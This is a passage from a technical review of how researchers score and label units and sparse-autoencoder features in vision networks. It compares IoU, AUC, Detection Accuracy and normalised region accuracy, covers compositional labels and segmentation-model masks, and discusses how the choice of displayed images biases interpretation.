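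The first two objections are sound, since many datasets have labels for whole images but no outlines. The third is weaker, because researchers can calculate the IoU expected by chance and bootstrap the score. AUC has a standard significance test, the Mann–Whitney test, but a significant result only means that activations differ between images with and without the concept, and in a large dataset even a slight difference is significant. INVERT can also choose among 1,473 ImageNet labels. Unless the researcher corrects for the number of labels, about seven of them would pass at a level of 0.005 for a unit unrelated to any of them.

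Bykov and colleagues compared the labels selected by each measure for the last convolutional layers of a ResNet18 trained on places. Labels selected by AUC had an average AUC of 0.90 and an average IoU of 0.006. Labels selected by IoU had an average AUC of 0.84 and an average IoU of 0.058. For one unit in an earlier layer, the label selected by IoU was "car" and the label selected by AUC was "ocean". The IoU for "ocean" was 0, yet ocean photographs were among the images with the highest average activation. They present this as evidence against IoU. But a unit that is moderately active across a whole photograph can have a high average activation even if no position passes the threshold, so the two labels may describe different parts of the unit's behaviour.

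INVERT correctly named 73% of the output units of another ResNet18, against 19% for Network Dissection. This is an unfair test of IoU, because a classifier's output unit gives a single number with no location. On two models whose outputs have locations, Network Dissection did almost as well as INVERT on one (95.1% against 98.8%) and equally well on the other.

A unit can also have a high AUC and still produce many false detections. If 100 of 10,000 images show a concept, a unit can have an AUC of 0.95 even though 495 images without the concept activate it more strongly than any image with it. Bykov and colleagues found that the highest AUC usually went to a single class with few images, so they added an option to require a minimum number of images per label. For one unit, a label covering 0.3% of the images had an AUC of 0.96, while a broader label covering 1.6% had 0.82. The missing-labels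 test reveals the same weakness, a preference for narrow labels.

AUC remains common in work that tests labels on generated images. The ordinary photographs used for comparison may also contain the concept without being labelled for it, but these missing labels barely affect AUC. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) reports both AUC and correlation for a method in which a language model proposes labels. For a ResNet50 trained on places, its labels scored higher than those of an older method, Describe-and-Dissect, on AUC (0.94 against 0.84) but lower on correlation (0.036 against 0.057). The two scores were computed on different images, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole disagreement. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) also reports both measures.

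### Counting the images where a unit finds the concept

Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, wanted a measure that does not automatically favour longer labels. Compositional labels join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, as in "tennis court OR baseball field". A search for the highest IoU can always keep the shorter label, so allowing more concepts never lowers the best score. One unit's IoU rose from 0.049 to 0.169 as its label grew into a list of sports grounds.

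Detection Accuracy is

(images where the unit's mask overlaps the concept) / (images that contain the concept)

One shared pixel is enough for an image to count. For images A to C in the earlier example, Detection Accuracy is 2/3, which reveals the complete miss in B. But false alarms have no effect on the score, so a unit that marked every pixel of every image would score 1.

In a ResNet18, three-concept labels had a higher IoU than single-concept labels for 99.8% of units, but a higher Detection Accuracy for only 43%. Makinwa and colleagues also correlated both scores with the network's classification accuracy on images where the unit was active and its single-concept label was present. The correlation was 0.58 for Detection Accuracy and 0.04 for IoU. They think this suggests that Detection Accuracy better reflects which concepts matter to the network's answers, although a correlation doesn't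 prove that the network uses them. When they used Detection Accuracy to choose the labels, these correlations fell, so they suggest using it only to decide when a label is long enough.

IoU can rise sharply while Detection Accuracy barely changes. In one result from *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), replacing human annotations with masks from a segmentation model raised IoU from 0.077 to 0.269, but Detection Accuracy only from 0.362 to 0.369. The new labels covered much more of the area that the units marked, but the units detected the labelled concepts in about the same share of images.

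### Averaging IoU over activation thresholds

Another way to address the threshold problem is to use many thresholds. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, mark the n% of pixels in an image with the highest detector output, calculate IoU for a range of n, and take the area under the resulting curve.

The raw area depends heavily on the size of the concept. If n runs from 0 to 100%, a random ranking of pixels gets an area of about 0.31 for a concept that fills half the image. A perfect ranking gets only 0.28 for a concept that fills a tenth of it. Kuroki and Yamasaki therefore rescale the area:

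NRA = (area − random area) / (perfect area − random area)

Normalised region accuracy (NRA) is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one, whatever the concept's size. The share of cases where NRA exceeds 0.5 is also reported.

They used NRA to test their own detectors, which are weighted combinations of activation maps, on Broden. With a ResNet50, the combinations averaged 0.361 and single units chosen by CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.334. For each concept, they used NRA itself to pick the best of four candidate maps, which inflates both averages. With only each method's first choice, the combinations averaged 0.239 and the single units 0.220. Single units did better on colours in the best-of-four comparison.

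Because NRA ranks pixels within one image, it cannot measure false alarms. Every image has a top 5% of pixels, even if the detector's output is weak throughout. A dog detector could outline dogs perfectly and respond just as strongly to cats in other photographs without its score falling.

### What each measure catches and misses

| Measure | Errors it catches | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
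| IoU and F1 | False detections and missed examples | Differences in strength above the threshold; labels that are too narrow, if the unit marks much less than the concept fills |
| Precision | False detections; labels that are too narrow | Missed examples; labels that are too broad |
| Recall | Missed examples; labels that are too broad | False detections; labels that are too narrow |
| Accuracy | Both kinds of error for common concepts | Most errors for rare concepts |
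| AUC | Activations that are no higher when the concept is present | Numerous false detections for rare concepts; labels that are too narrow |
| Correlation | Both kinds of error, and strong responses to the wrong thing | Weak but consistent responses, if a few extreme activations dominate |
| Cosine similarity | Much the same as correlation when average activation is low | Poor matches to very common concepts, if average activation is high |
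| AUPRC | Both kinds of error, including for rare concepts | Differences in strength above the threshold |
| Detection Accuracy | Images where the unit misses the concept completely | False alarms and poor outlines |
| NRA | Poor placement within an image, without relying on one threshold | False alarms in images without the concept |

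## Matching discovered features to concepts

These measures all compare one detector with one label. A single unit or a discovered feature starts without a label, so researchers name it after the concept it matches best. They therefore use the same IoU score to choose the name and to argue that the name is right.

### The search over all pairs

The search produces a grid of scores, with a row for each feature and a column for each concept. For 512 features and Broden's 1,197 concepts, the grid has about 613,000 entries. Network Dissection labels each feature with the concept that scores highest in its row. Studies of sparse autoencoders often search by column instead, choosing the highest-scoring feature as the detector for each concept. The two methods can produce very different matches, as these invented scores show.

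| Feature | dog | cat | grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Taking the best match in each row makes A and B dog detectors and C a grass detector, with no detector for cats. Taking the best match in each column assigns A to both dogs and cats and leaves B unmatched. The average over columns can therefore be high even if many features match no concept, and the average over rows can be high even if many features match the same one. The search labels C "grass" at an IoU of only 0.03 because it always returns the best match, however weak. An acceptance threshold such as 0.04 is meant to remove matches like this.

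The highest of many noisy scores also tends to overestimate the true IoU. In the earlier example, the best of 256 units scored about 0.058, although its true IoU was 0.03. The best score would be about 0.065 with 3,072 features and about 0.070 with 16,384. A larger dictionary of features can therefore score higher on every concept even if none of its features are better.

Klotz and colleagues observed this inflation. To compare autoencoders of different sizes, they take each one's matching score and subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder with random weights, computed with the same matching procedure. This makes averages more comparable, but researchers cannot use it to determine how much of a single feature's score is due to chance. It may also subtract some real matching, since random directions can match real concepts to some extent, as the rotated units in AlexNet did.

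The direct remedy is to measure the winner again on fresh images, as Fong and Vedaldi did for single units. Doumanoglou and colleagues apply the same split to the choice of a label:

c* = argmax_c IoU(c, training images)

reported score = IoU(c*, validation images)

Chance matches that raised a label's score on the training images are unlikely to recur in the validation images. In the example with 16,384 features, the winner's score would fall from 0.070 back to about 0.03. Scoring again doesn't correct a wrong label, though. If "horse" beat "sheep" by luck, the feature is still labeled "horse", but with an unbiased score. The bias also returns if researchers use the validation scores to make another selection, such as averaging only the features that pass 0.04.

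### Detectors learned as pairs of directions

Doumanoglou and colleagues used this procedure to test the learned features whose S¹ and S² scores appeared earlier. Each feature is a pair of directions in a layer's activations. The decoding direction, which is the only one IoU tests, is used to detect the concept. Multiplying it with the activations at one position and subtracting a learned threshold shows whether the concept is there. The encoding direction describes how the activations change when more of the concept is present, so researchers can shift the activations along it and see whether the network's answer changes. The two directions generally differ because a good detector must be unaffected by other things that vary in the activations.

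To find the pairs without labels, the method clusters the activations of image patches and favours solutions in which each patch belongs to few clusters. It also aligns the points where the detectors' outputs are uncertain with points where the network's predictions are uncertain.

In a ResNet18 trained on places, Doumanoglou and colleagues report a mean IoU of about 0.11 for 512 learned detectors and 0.07 for the 512 single units. Precision over patches was 0.82 for the learned detectors and 0.69 for the units, while recall was about 0.2 for both. The learned detectors therefore did better mainly because they made fewer false detections, and both they and the units missed around four-fifths of the patches showing their concept.

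In EfficientNet, a network trained on object photographs, principal components had a mean IoU of 0.04, slightly above the 0.03 of both the learned detectors and the single units. But their S², which counts only the best detector for each concept, was 3.1, compared with 19.1 for the learned detectors. Most of the 1,280 components must have matched the same few concepts, which is not visible in a mean over detectors.

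### Labels made of several concepts

Some units have no good one-word name, like the AlexNet unit that responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) therefore let the label be a formula that joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and calculate IoU in the same way as before. One of their units has the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", so its reference mask contains every pixel labelled as water or river except the blue ones.

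Combining concepts into formulas makes the search much larger. Mu and Andreas labelled the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on places, using 1,105 concepts. These concepts and the operators OR, AND and AND NOT give about 12 billion formulas of exactly three concepts, counting different orders separately. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, estimate that an exhaustive search in this setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations.

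Mu and Andreas used beam search instead. The program scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It then joins each of these to every other concept with each operator, which gives about 33,000 formulas, and again keeps the best ten. It repeats this until the formulas reach a set length. With up to ten concepts per formula, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 to 0.099.

A way of writing IoU that La Rosa and Gilpin use shows why the score rises so easily. Let N be the number of pixels the unit marks, I the number of those that the label also covers, and E the number of label pixels outside the unit's mask. Then

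IoU = I / (N + E)

Suppose that OR adds a concept covering i more of the marked pixels and e more unmarked ones. The new score is (I + i) / (N + E + e), which is higher than the old one whenever

i / e > I / (N + E)

The right-hand side is the current IoU. If that is 0.05, adding a concept to the label raises the IoU when the concept adds more than one marked pixel for every 20 unmarked ones. For example, suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, and "bullring" covers 60 of them and 200 others, for an IoU of 60/1,200, or 0.05. If "pitch" adds 40 marked pixels and 400 unmarked ones, the IoU rises to 100/1,600, or 0.0625, although the unit marks only 9% of the added area. An unrelated concept would not raise the IoU, because with the usual activation threshold it has about one marked pixel for every 200 unmarked ones, but a concept that often appears near the unit's real target might well do so.

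AND NOT removes a concept whose pixels lie mostly outside the unit's mask. AND keeps only the pixels that have both labels. If two concepts never share a pixel, AND leaves nothing and AND NOT changes nothing, so only OR can improve the score. Object labels rarely overlap, so many formulas are lists of objects joined by OR.

A longer list of concepts sometimes describes a unit better. The unit whose label grew into a list of sports grounds had the misleading single-concept label "bullring". But when Mu and Andreas read the ten-concept formulas of 128 randomly chosen units, they judged that 31% of the units responded to at least some unrelated things. Among the 88 units they considered meaningful, 28 had formulas whose words had no obvious connection. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" makes sense only after one notices the vertical rails in the images, for which Broden has no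 label. IoU does not distinguish such a formula from a list of unrelated concepts.

Mu and Andreas found some indirect evidence that the formulas are informative. The network was more accurate on images that activated units with a high IoU (correlation 0.31), and the correlation grew as the formulas got longer. Makinwa and colleagues found a much weaker correlation, which may be because they used a narrower selection of images.

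Selection bias is a more serious problem for formulas than for single concepts. Each round of the search picks the highest-scoring formulas from tens of thousands, and Mu and Andreas report the IoU on the same images they used for the search. A final term such as "AND NOT railing" may reflect a handful of photographs. Choosing each formula on half of the images and scoring it on the other half would show how much of the rise in IoU from 0.059 to 0.099 remains on images not used in the search.

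Beam search can also err in the opposite direction by missing the best formula. If "red" and "car" both rank below tenth on their own, the program never tries "red AND car", even if that formula describes the unit perfectly. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* presents a faster search, but it guarantees only the best formula within the beam. La Rosa and Gilpin later built a search that guarantees the best formula overall. It calculates the highest IoU each partial formula could still reach and drops those that cannot lead to the best one. They found that when concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the formulas from beam search were not the best available. An exact search makes the label independent of the beam's size, but it also fits the chance patterns in one set of images more closely, so checking its labels on a second set is at least as important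 as it is for beam search.

### Masks from a segmentation model

Formulas can still use only the concepts that someone has outlined. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* removes this limit with CAT-Seg, a segmentation model that accepts any list of words and assigns each pixel the word that fits it best. The researcher lists the concepts, CAT-Seg produces the reference masks, and a beam search finds formulas of up to three concepts. The method also divides each unit's activations into five ranges and labels each range separately. The predicted mask for each range contains the positions whose activations fall within that range.

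The test most comparable with earlier work used the ADE20K validation images, which have human masks, and 512 units of a ResNet18 trained on places. CAT-Seg received the same list of concepts that the human annotators had used.

| Activation range | IoU with human masks | IoU with CAT-Seg masks | Concepts shared by the two sets of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.219 | 0.212 | 86% |
| Second | 0.132 | 0.130 | 91% |
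| Fourth | 0.083 | 0.090 | 70% |
| Highest | 0.070 | 0.079 | 56% |

The paper's CAT-Seg figures for the middle range repeat those for the second range, apparently by mistake. The high scores in the lowest range are not very informative, because weak activations there often match no concept and the search then assigns a default label such as "building" or "person". In the highest range, the two sets of masks give similar scores but differ on almost half of the concepts. Similar average scores are therefore poor evidence that a segmentation model will give units the same names that people would.

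Some disagreements are harmless, such as "CD player" in one set and "video player" in the other. Others are errors by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. CAT-Seg must assign every pixel a word from the list, so when the right word is missing, it can mislabel the pixel instead of leaving it unlabelled.

These errors can raise a unit's IoU, as in the earlier example of the wolf labelled as a dog, but they can also lower it. A detector that outlined the real objects perfectly would score only as high as the segmentation model's own IoU with those objects. The unit and the segmentation model may also make the same mistakes, because vision networks trained on similar photographs may confuse the same things. Researchers can check a sample of the model's masks by hand to estimate how often it is wrong, then overlay the unit's masks to see whether the unit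 is wrong in the same places.

Automatic masks are most useful where human ones don't exist. The paper also labelled 2,048 units of a network that identifies bird species, using bird photographs and a list of species, colours and body parts. In the highest activation range, the mean IoU was 0.077. Running the same network on ADE20K with human masks gave 0.052, but some units scored far higher, including 0.328 for "pool table" and 0.22 for "car". Those scores may accurately describe how the units respond to indoor and street scenes, but they aren't useful for understanding how the units respond to birds. In a user study, 100 participants rated the relevance of the bird-specific labels at 4.30 out of 5 and that of the ADE20K labels at 1.51.

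The same study exposed a weakness of human ratings. A third method took its masks from a segmentation model limited to the classes of MS COCO, and many of its labels were as broad as "bird" or "animal". Its mean IoU was only 0.029 in the highest range. Participants still gave these labels the best rating for matching the marked regions, 3.83 against 3.32 for the more specific ones, because a broad label such as "bird" fits any picture of a bird.

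Users can also revise the list of concepts after looking at the results. One unit in the network trained on places seemed to respond to shop windows, but its label was "trade name, brand name, brand, marque", with an IoU of 0.093. Adding the missing concepts improved both the label and the IoU. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* argues that such additions are safe because the search discards any new concept that fits worse than the existing ones. But the user picks the new concepts after seeing what activates the unit, which adds another round of selection on the same images.

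### Autoencoder features on vision transformers

Recent work on discovered features mostly uses vision transformers, where a sparse autoencoder represents the activations of each image patch as a few active features. A 224 by 224 pixel image split into 14 by 14 pixel patches gives a 16 by 16 grid, so each feature has an activation map much like that of a convolutional unit. Because most features are exactly zero on most patches, researchers can often skip the usual activation threshold and use every patch where the feature is above zero as the predicted mask. The area of this mask can vary between features.

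Few of these studies report IoU. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* instead uses average precision, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds. Its autoencoders, trained on DINOv3 with 16,384 features, were selected using the ADE20K training images and evaluated on the validation images. For 26% of the ADE20K classes, the best feature had an average precision of at least 0.3. The figure was 8% for principal components and for a related factorisation method, and 3% for k-means clustering. A version of the autoencoder that learns general features before specific ones reached 41%.

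This lead may come partly from the number of candidates, since the principal components and the factorisation offered only 256 each. The k-means result shows that having more candidates is not enough. K-means also had 16,384 clusters, and 80% of the 16 patches that best fitted a cluster came from one class, against 75% for the basic autoencoder. But k-means puts each patch in exactly one cluster, so with this many clusters it probably cuts every class into small pieces, none of which covers much of the class.

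### Why one object splits among several features

Autoencoders have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a dog fills 100 patches and four features each respond to a different 25 of them, with no false detections. Together the features cover the dog exactly, but each one alone has an IoU of only 0.25. A search for one feature per concept would find only a mediocre dog detector, even though the autoencoder has completely separated the dog from its surroundings.

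*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) traces this splitting to the training objective. The loss penalizes reconstruction errors and active features in each patch separately, then sums over patches, so shuffling the patches of an image would leave the total unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't favor a feature that covers a whole dog over several that cover scattered pieces of it. The limit on active features can make the problem worse, because fragments or mixtures of concepts sometimes reconstruct the activations better than whole concepts do.

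Their alternative splits the features into two groups. One group describes what a patch shares with its neighbours, and the other describes local details such as edges and small objects. Training adds a penalty for the shared group that grows with the differences between neighbouring patches:

Σ w_ij · ‖s_i − s_j‖²

Here s_i is the list of shared features for patch i, and w_ij is positive for patches that are close together and zero otherwise. A feature that switches on and off inside an object now incurs a larger penalty than one that stays on throughout. A corresponding term for the other group rewards differences between neighbouring patches.

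To test the result, they trained both kinds of autoencoder on the patch activations of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, and compared the features with ADE20K masks. For each class, they found the feature with the highest F1 over the images containing that class. They divided this score by the F1 of a classifier trained with labels on the same activations, then averaged the ratios over the classes that the classifier recognised well. The average was 57.5% for the ordinary autoencoder and 65.4% for the new one. If the classifier's F1 were 0.8, these ratios would correspond to IoUs of about 0.30 and 0.35.

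The penalty accounts for most of the improvement. In the standard design, a patch's shared features come only from its neighbours, so a high score might partly reflect guesses from context. In a variant that used the patch's own activations, the penalty still raised the result by a median of 6.5 points, and switching to neighbours added about 2 more points. A much stronger penalty made the matches far worse.

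The smoother features are easier to match with objects, but the share of the activations' variance that the autoencoder could reconstruct fell from 70% to 52%, so they leave out more of what the network computes. Mencattini and colleagues picked the best of 3,072 features using the same images they scored it on, so both results are probably somewhat too high. The comparison should still be fair, since both autoencoders had the same number of features. Neither result includes false alarms on images without the class, because those images were not scored.

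Klotz and colleagues leave the autoencoder as it is and change the matching. Their program picks the feature that best matches a concept, removes the examples it already covers, and looks for another feature that matches the remainder. It stops when the F1 of the combined features no longer improves. The result is like a compositional label, except that OR joins features instead of concepts. In the example with the dog, it would recover all four pieces. They used labels for whole images, but the same procedure could work on patches. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better under this procedure, but their matched features tended to respond less reliably when a single attribute of an image changed.

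### Where DINOv2 and CLIP place their features

A feature can also respond to the right concept in the wrong part of the image. This seems to happen much more often in CLIP, which learns to match whole images with their captions, than in DINOv2, which learns from images alone. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a localisation accuracy of 0.927 for DINOv2 and 0.201 for CLIP.

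To get these figures, Kravets and colleagues fed each vision model's patch activations through a trained connecting layer into Gemma-2-2B, a language model. The features came from an autoencoder trained on text, not on the vision models, and already had written descriptions. For 380 MS COCO images, they took the three most active features at each layer and used another language model to keep those whose descriptions named an object in the picture. Each score is the proportion of cases in which the most active patch fell inside the box around that object, not an IoU score.

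The test is much easier than outlining an object. One patch anywhere in the box is enough, even if it shows background, so a random patch would pass with a probability equal to the box's share of the image. For boxes that fill a fifth of the image, CLIP's 0.201 would be no better than chance. The test also excludes features whose concepts don't appear in the image, so it doesn't measure how often a model activates the wrong concept.

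The size of the gap depends heavily on the language model.

| Language model | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.927 | 0.201 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.918 | 0.642 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.913 | 0.261 |

Kravets and colleagues attribute CLIP's low scores to its training, which rewards a good summary of the image but does little to preserve where details are. DINOv2's consistently higher scores fit this explanation. However, CLIP's own activations were the same in all three rows, so the increase to 0.642 must come from the connecting layer or the language model, and 0.201 is not a fixed property of CLIP.

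*CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that CLIP's patches contain usable information about location. It trains a small additional layer to average CLIP's activations over patches that a DINO model would treat as similar, and then trains an autoencoder on the smoothed patches. The resulting features had localisation scores of 44.3 on PartImageNet, whose masks outline parts of objects, and 44.5 on COCO-Stuff, whose masks also label backgrounds such as grass and sky. Both scores were higher than those of earlier methods for extracting concepts. A feature built directly on CLIP's patches may therefore have a low IoU because its map is misplaced or noisy, even if the feature reliably indicates that the concept is somewhere in the image.

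## Choosing the images to inspect

An IoU score can summarise thousands of images, but a paper has room for perhaps ten or twenty, and the choice has a large effect on how good a detector looks. Many papers print the images that activate the detector most strongly. Fong and Vedaldi argue that this favours cases that are easy to interpret and may not represent the detector's usual behaviour. They propose choosing images from across the range of per-image scores, so that the pictures are informative about ordinary examples too.

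### What each selection rule shows

| Images | Question they answer | Labels required for the selection |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating images | What does the detector respond to most strongly? | None |
| Images with the highest per-image IoU | How well does the detector outline the concept at its best? | Outlines |
| Decile sample of per-image IoU | How much does the quality of the masks vary? | Outlines |
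| Random images with the concept | What does the detector do on a typical example? | Presence of the concept |
| Random images without the concept | How often does the detector respond to something else? | Presence of the concept |

Ranking images by IoU requires outlines because the formula includes the reference mask. Ranking by activation requires only the network's output, so it also works on photographs that nobody has annotated. It can also find images that activate the detector strongly but don't contain the concept. An IoU ranking can't find these images because they score 0 or have no score. Missing labels can also lower an image's IoU ranking.

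To rank images by activation, researchers must first reduce each activation map to one number. Fong and Vedaldi use the highest value in the map or, for a concept vector, the highest weighted sum. An image therefore ranks high for a vector when many units with positive weights exceed their thresholds at the same position, regardless of how far they exceed them.

Other papers use the average over the map, which can change what a detector seems to respond to. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) compared four such calculations in a network trained to tie particular units to particular concepts. In the second layer, the top ten images for "bed" shared warm colours when ranked by the average, and boundaries between colours when ranked by the maximum. The paper attributes this difference to the average depending on the whole image and the maximum on a single place. A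 caption for top-activating images therefore needs to include the calculation used to rank them.

It also helps to show where in the image the detector responds. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found features considerably easier to interpret when the picture showed which patch had the highest activation and the class of the image. One first-layer feature responds to L-shaped corners only when they line up with the grid of patches, which would be very hard to guess from whole photographs.

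Images with the highest per-image IoU show a detector at its best. Fong and Vedaldi chose their pictures of the "farm animal torso" unit this way, using the four best validation images for each of "sheep", "horse" and "cow". These pictures are good evidence that the unit can respond to all three animals, but not that it usually does. A detector that outlines a concept well in only 1% of 500 images containing it would still provide five good examples.

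A random sample of images that contain the concept doesn't have this problem. If a detector misses the concept completely in 40% of such images, about four in a sample of ten should be complete misses.

Random images without the concept give an estimate of the detector's false-alarm rate. For a single unit with the usual threshold, many of these images will have no marked positions, since the unit marks less than one position per image on average. So to find out what causes the false alarms, a researcher should also look at the concept-free images with the highest activations. Fong and Vedaldi's "train" unit, for example, responds most strongly to images without trains. Some of the high-activation images may actually contain the concept, which would reveal a missing label.

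Images that barely activate a detector can also make its top images easier to interpret. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) asked an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, to predict which of two new images activated an autoencoder feature more strongly. The images were similar overall but had very different activations. For DINOv3 features on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, GPT-5.6-Terra was right 66.3% of the time after seeing the feature's top-activating images and 73.0% after also seeing low-activation images. Guessing would give 50%. Adding low-activation images raised accuracy in all eight combinations of dataset and vision model, by 1.7 to 6.9 percentage points, probably because they rule out some interpretations. For example, if every top image shows a flying bird with a white tail, but a flying bird with a dark tail barely activates the feature,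 "flying" is unlikely to be the right label.

However, people can also use such images to guess correctly without understanding the detector. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) examined a common test in which participants see the images that activate a unit most and least, and decide which of two new images activates it strongly. They replaced the most activating images with ones that ranked 25,000th out of 50,000, which reveal little or nothing about what the unit detects. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, compared with 50% for guessing. They could rule out one answer because the least activating images still showed what the unit does not respond to.

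Random images help test an explanation as well as find one. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) have a language model write an explanation of a feature from captions and activations for five of its ten top-activating images. A language model then uses the explanation to predict the activations in the other five and in five random images. If the test used only top images, an explanation as broad as "animal" might do well. The random images lower its score if some of them show animals that don't activate the feature.

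### Decile sampling

Fong and Vedaldi's decile sampling replaces the author's choice of pictures with a fixed rule. For one detector and one concept, the steps are:

1. Take the labelled images that contain the concept.
2. Make the predicted mask for each image and calculate its per-image IoU.
3. Remove the images that score 0.
4. Sort the remaining n images from the lowest score to the highest.
5. For k = 1 to 10, display the image at position k·n/10, rounded up, with the predicted mask drawn over it.

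The paper describes the last step only as selecting an example at each decile, so other ways of rounding would also fit.

Fong and Vedaldi used this rule to compare the best single unit with the learned combination of units in AlexNet's conv5. For "dog" and "airplane", the combination's masks were informative for most images, even in the lowest decile. The single units' masks were readable only in the higher deciles, although the top-activating images for the same units look convincing. The supplement has similar figures for "house", "plant" and "train".

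Fong and Vedaldi themselves judged how readable the masks were, and they knew which detector had produced each one. Ratings from people who didn't know would be stronger evidence. Still, their judgement is consistent with the IoU scores, which were also higher on average for the combination.

Removing the zeros in step 3 changes the published decile figures a lot, because the best single unit scored 0 on many images. Suppose 100 images contain a concept and a unit scores 0 on 40 of them. The ten displayed images then come only from the other 60. The table shows where some of the displayed images rank among all 100, where 1 is the worst.

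| Displayed image | Position if zeros are removed | Position if zeros are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 46 | 10 (scores 0) |
| 4th | 64 | 40 (scores 0) |
| 5th | 70 | 50 |
| 10th | 100 | 100 |

With the images of zero IoU removed, the fifth image shown ranks above 69 of the 100 images, though a reader might take it as typical. If those images were kept, the first four shown would be complete misses, in line with the true miss rate of 40%.

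The omission can also distort a comparison between two detectors. If the learned combination scores 0 on only 5 of the 100 images, its first displayed image is 15th from the bottom, while the single unit's is 46th. The reader then compares a poor result for the combination with a middling one for the unit. Fong and Vedaldi's figures may therefore understate the combination's advantage if it has fewer zeros and if they sampled each detector's scores separately, as their description suggests.

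A score of 0 can mean that the detector marked nothing or that it marked only the wrong pixels. A lower activation threshold might correct an empty mask, but a misplaced mask suggests that the detector responds to something else in the scene, such as the track beside a train. A figure that includes images with a score of 0 lets readers see which failure is more common.

### How the meaning can change with activation

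Decile sampling uses only images of one named concept, so it can't show what else a detector responds to. To see that, researchers need images that activate the detector to different degrees, whether or not they contain the concept.

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) steered a diffusion model to generate images that activated a DINOv3 feature to different degrees. At lower activations, the images showed green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court, often without a clear ball. At higher activations, they consistently contained a tennis ball, while the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the strongest examples would probably call the feature a ball detector and miss its response to courts. This is a single example, and some of what the images show may come from the diffusion model rather than the feature.

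Real photographs show similar changes. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found a ResNet-50 unit that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, one unit responds to streets in increasingly specific settings as activation rises, while another responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different levels. The paper also finds that lower activations often mark the area around the object that the highest activations mark, like the court around the ball.

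In the same paper, about 85% of 128 units were judged to respond to unrelated concepts somewhere in their full range of activations. Mu and Andreas found 31% for the highest activations alone. The paper warns that such judgements are subjective. Labels that mean little could also have inflated the 85% somewhat, since the search gave 93% of the lowest activation ranges only the default labels that it also gives to untrained networks.

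Weaker activations matter because the network uses them too. Oikarinen and Weng set each unit of the ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how this changed the network's accuracy and loss on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. On average, the 15 top-activating images accounted for 0.26% of a unit's total effect, although each mattered nearly nine times as much as an average image. The top 10% of images accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

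Images at lower activations may show a different subject because the dataset has run out of examples of the unit's concept, not because the unit has a second role. For *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng drew random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% for each unit. The units' descriptions fitted the top 0.1% well, but images in the wider groups often showed things only slightly related to the description. Descriptions of simple properties such as colours held up better. They point out that the dataset has few images of each complex concept. ImageNet's validation set, for example, has 50 images per class, which is exactly 0.1% of the total, so even a perfect detector for one class would run out of examples beyond that point. Printing the activation under each image helps to identify a second role, because a unit that has one would still respond clearly to the remaining images, while a perfect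 detector would hardly respond to them.

Some units also respond consistently at every activation level. *Curve Detectors* (2020) classified images that activated curve-detecting units to different degrees. The weak activations came from shapes that resemble curves, such as edges and angles, and the study concluded that any second function must be rare.

*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* proposes using medium activations to find confounding concepts, which a network has learned to associate with a class although they don't define it. The paper demonstrates the method on a synthetic dataset, so it may work less well on ordinary photographs, where many more things occur together.

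A researcher can sample the whole range of activations by dividing it into ten intervals of equal width and drawing random images from each. Dividing the images into ten groups of equal size would work badly for sparse features, because a feature that is active on fewer than 10% of images would be inactive in nine of the groups. Using a single cut-off is also a poor choice. Zhou, Luo and colleagues argue that most images above a high cut-off lie only just above it, because strong activations are rare, and that a small change in the cut-off can change many of the selected examples.

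Looking at a few images from each interval takes little time. Scoring an explanation over the whole range takes much more work, because someone has to label every image for the concept. *Beyond Top Activations*, which uses the correlation between activations and labels on datasets of 50,000 images, reports techniques that cut the labeling cost by a factor of about 40.

### Displayed masks and scored masks

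The mask shown in a figure may differ from the one used to calculate the score. Fong and Vedaldi threshold maps before enlarging them when they calculate scores, but in several figures, including those of top-activating images, they enlarge the maps first, which gives smoother masks. They don't specify the order in the captions of the decile figures.

In the earlier example of a two-by-two map, enlarging the map before thresholding marked 11 pixels when the activation was 10 and 3 pixels when it was 3, while thresholding first marked 4 pixels both times. Suppose the object fills the three-by-three square in the same corner as the activation.

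| Activation | IoU of the smoother, displayed mask | IoU of the scored mask |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9/11 = 0.82 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| 3 | 3/9 = 0.33 | 4/9 = 0.44 |

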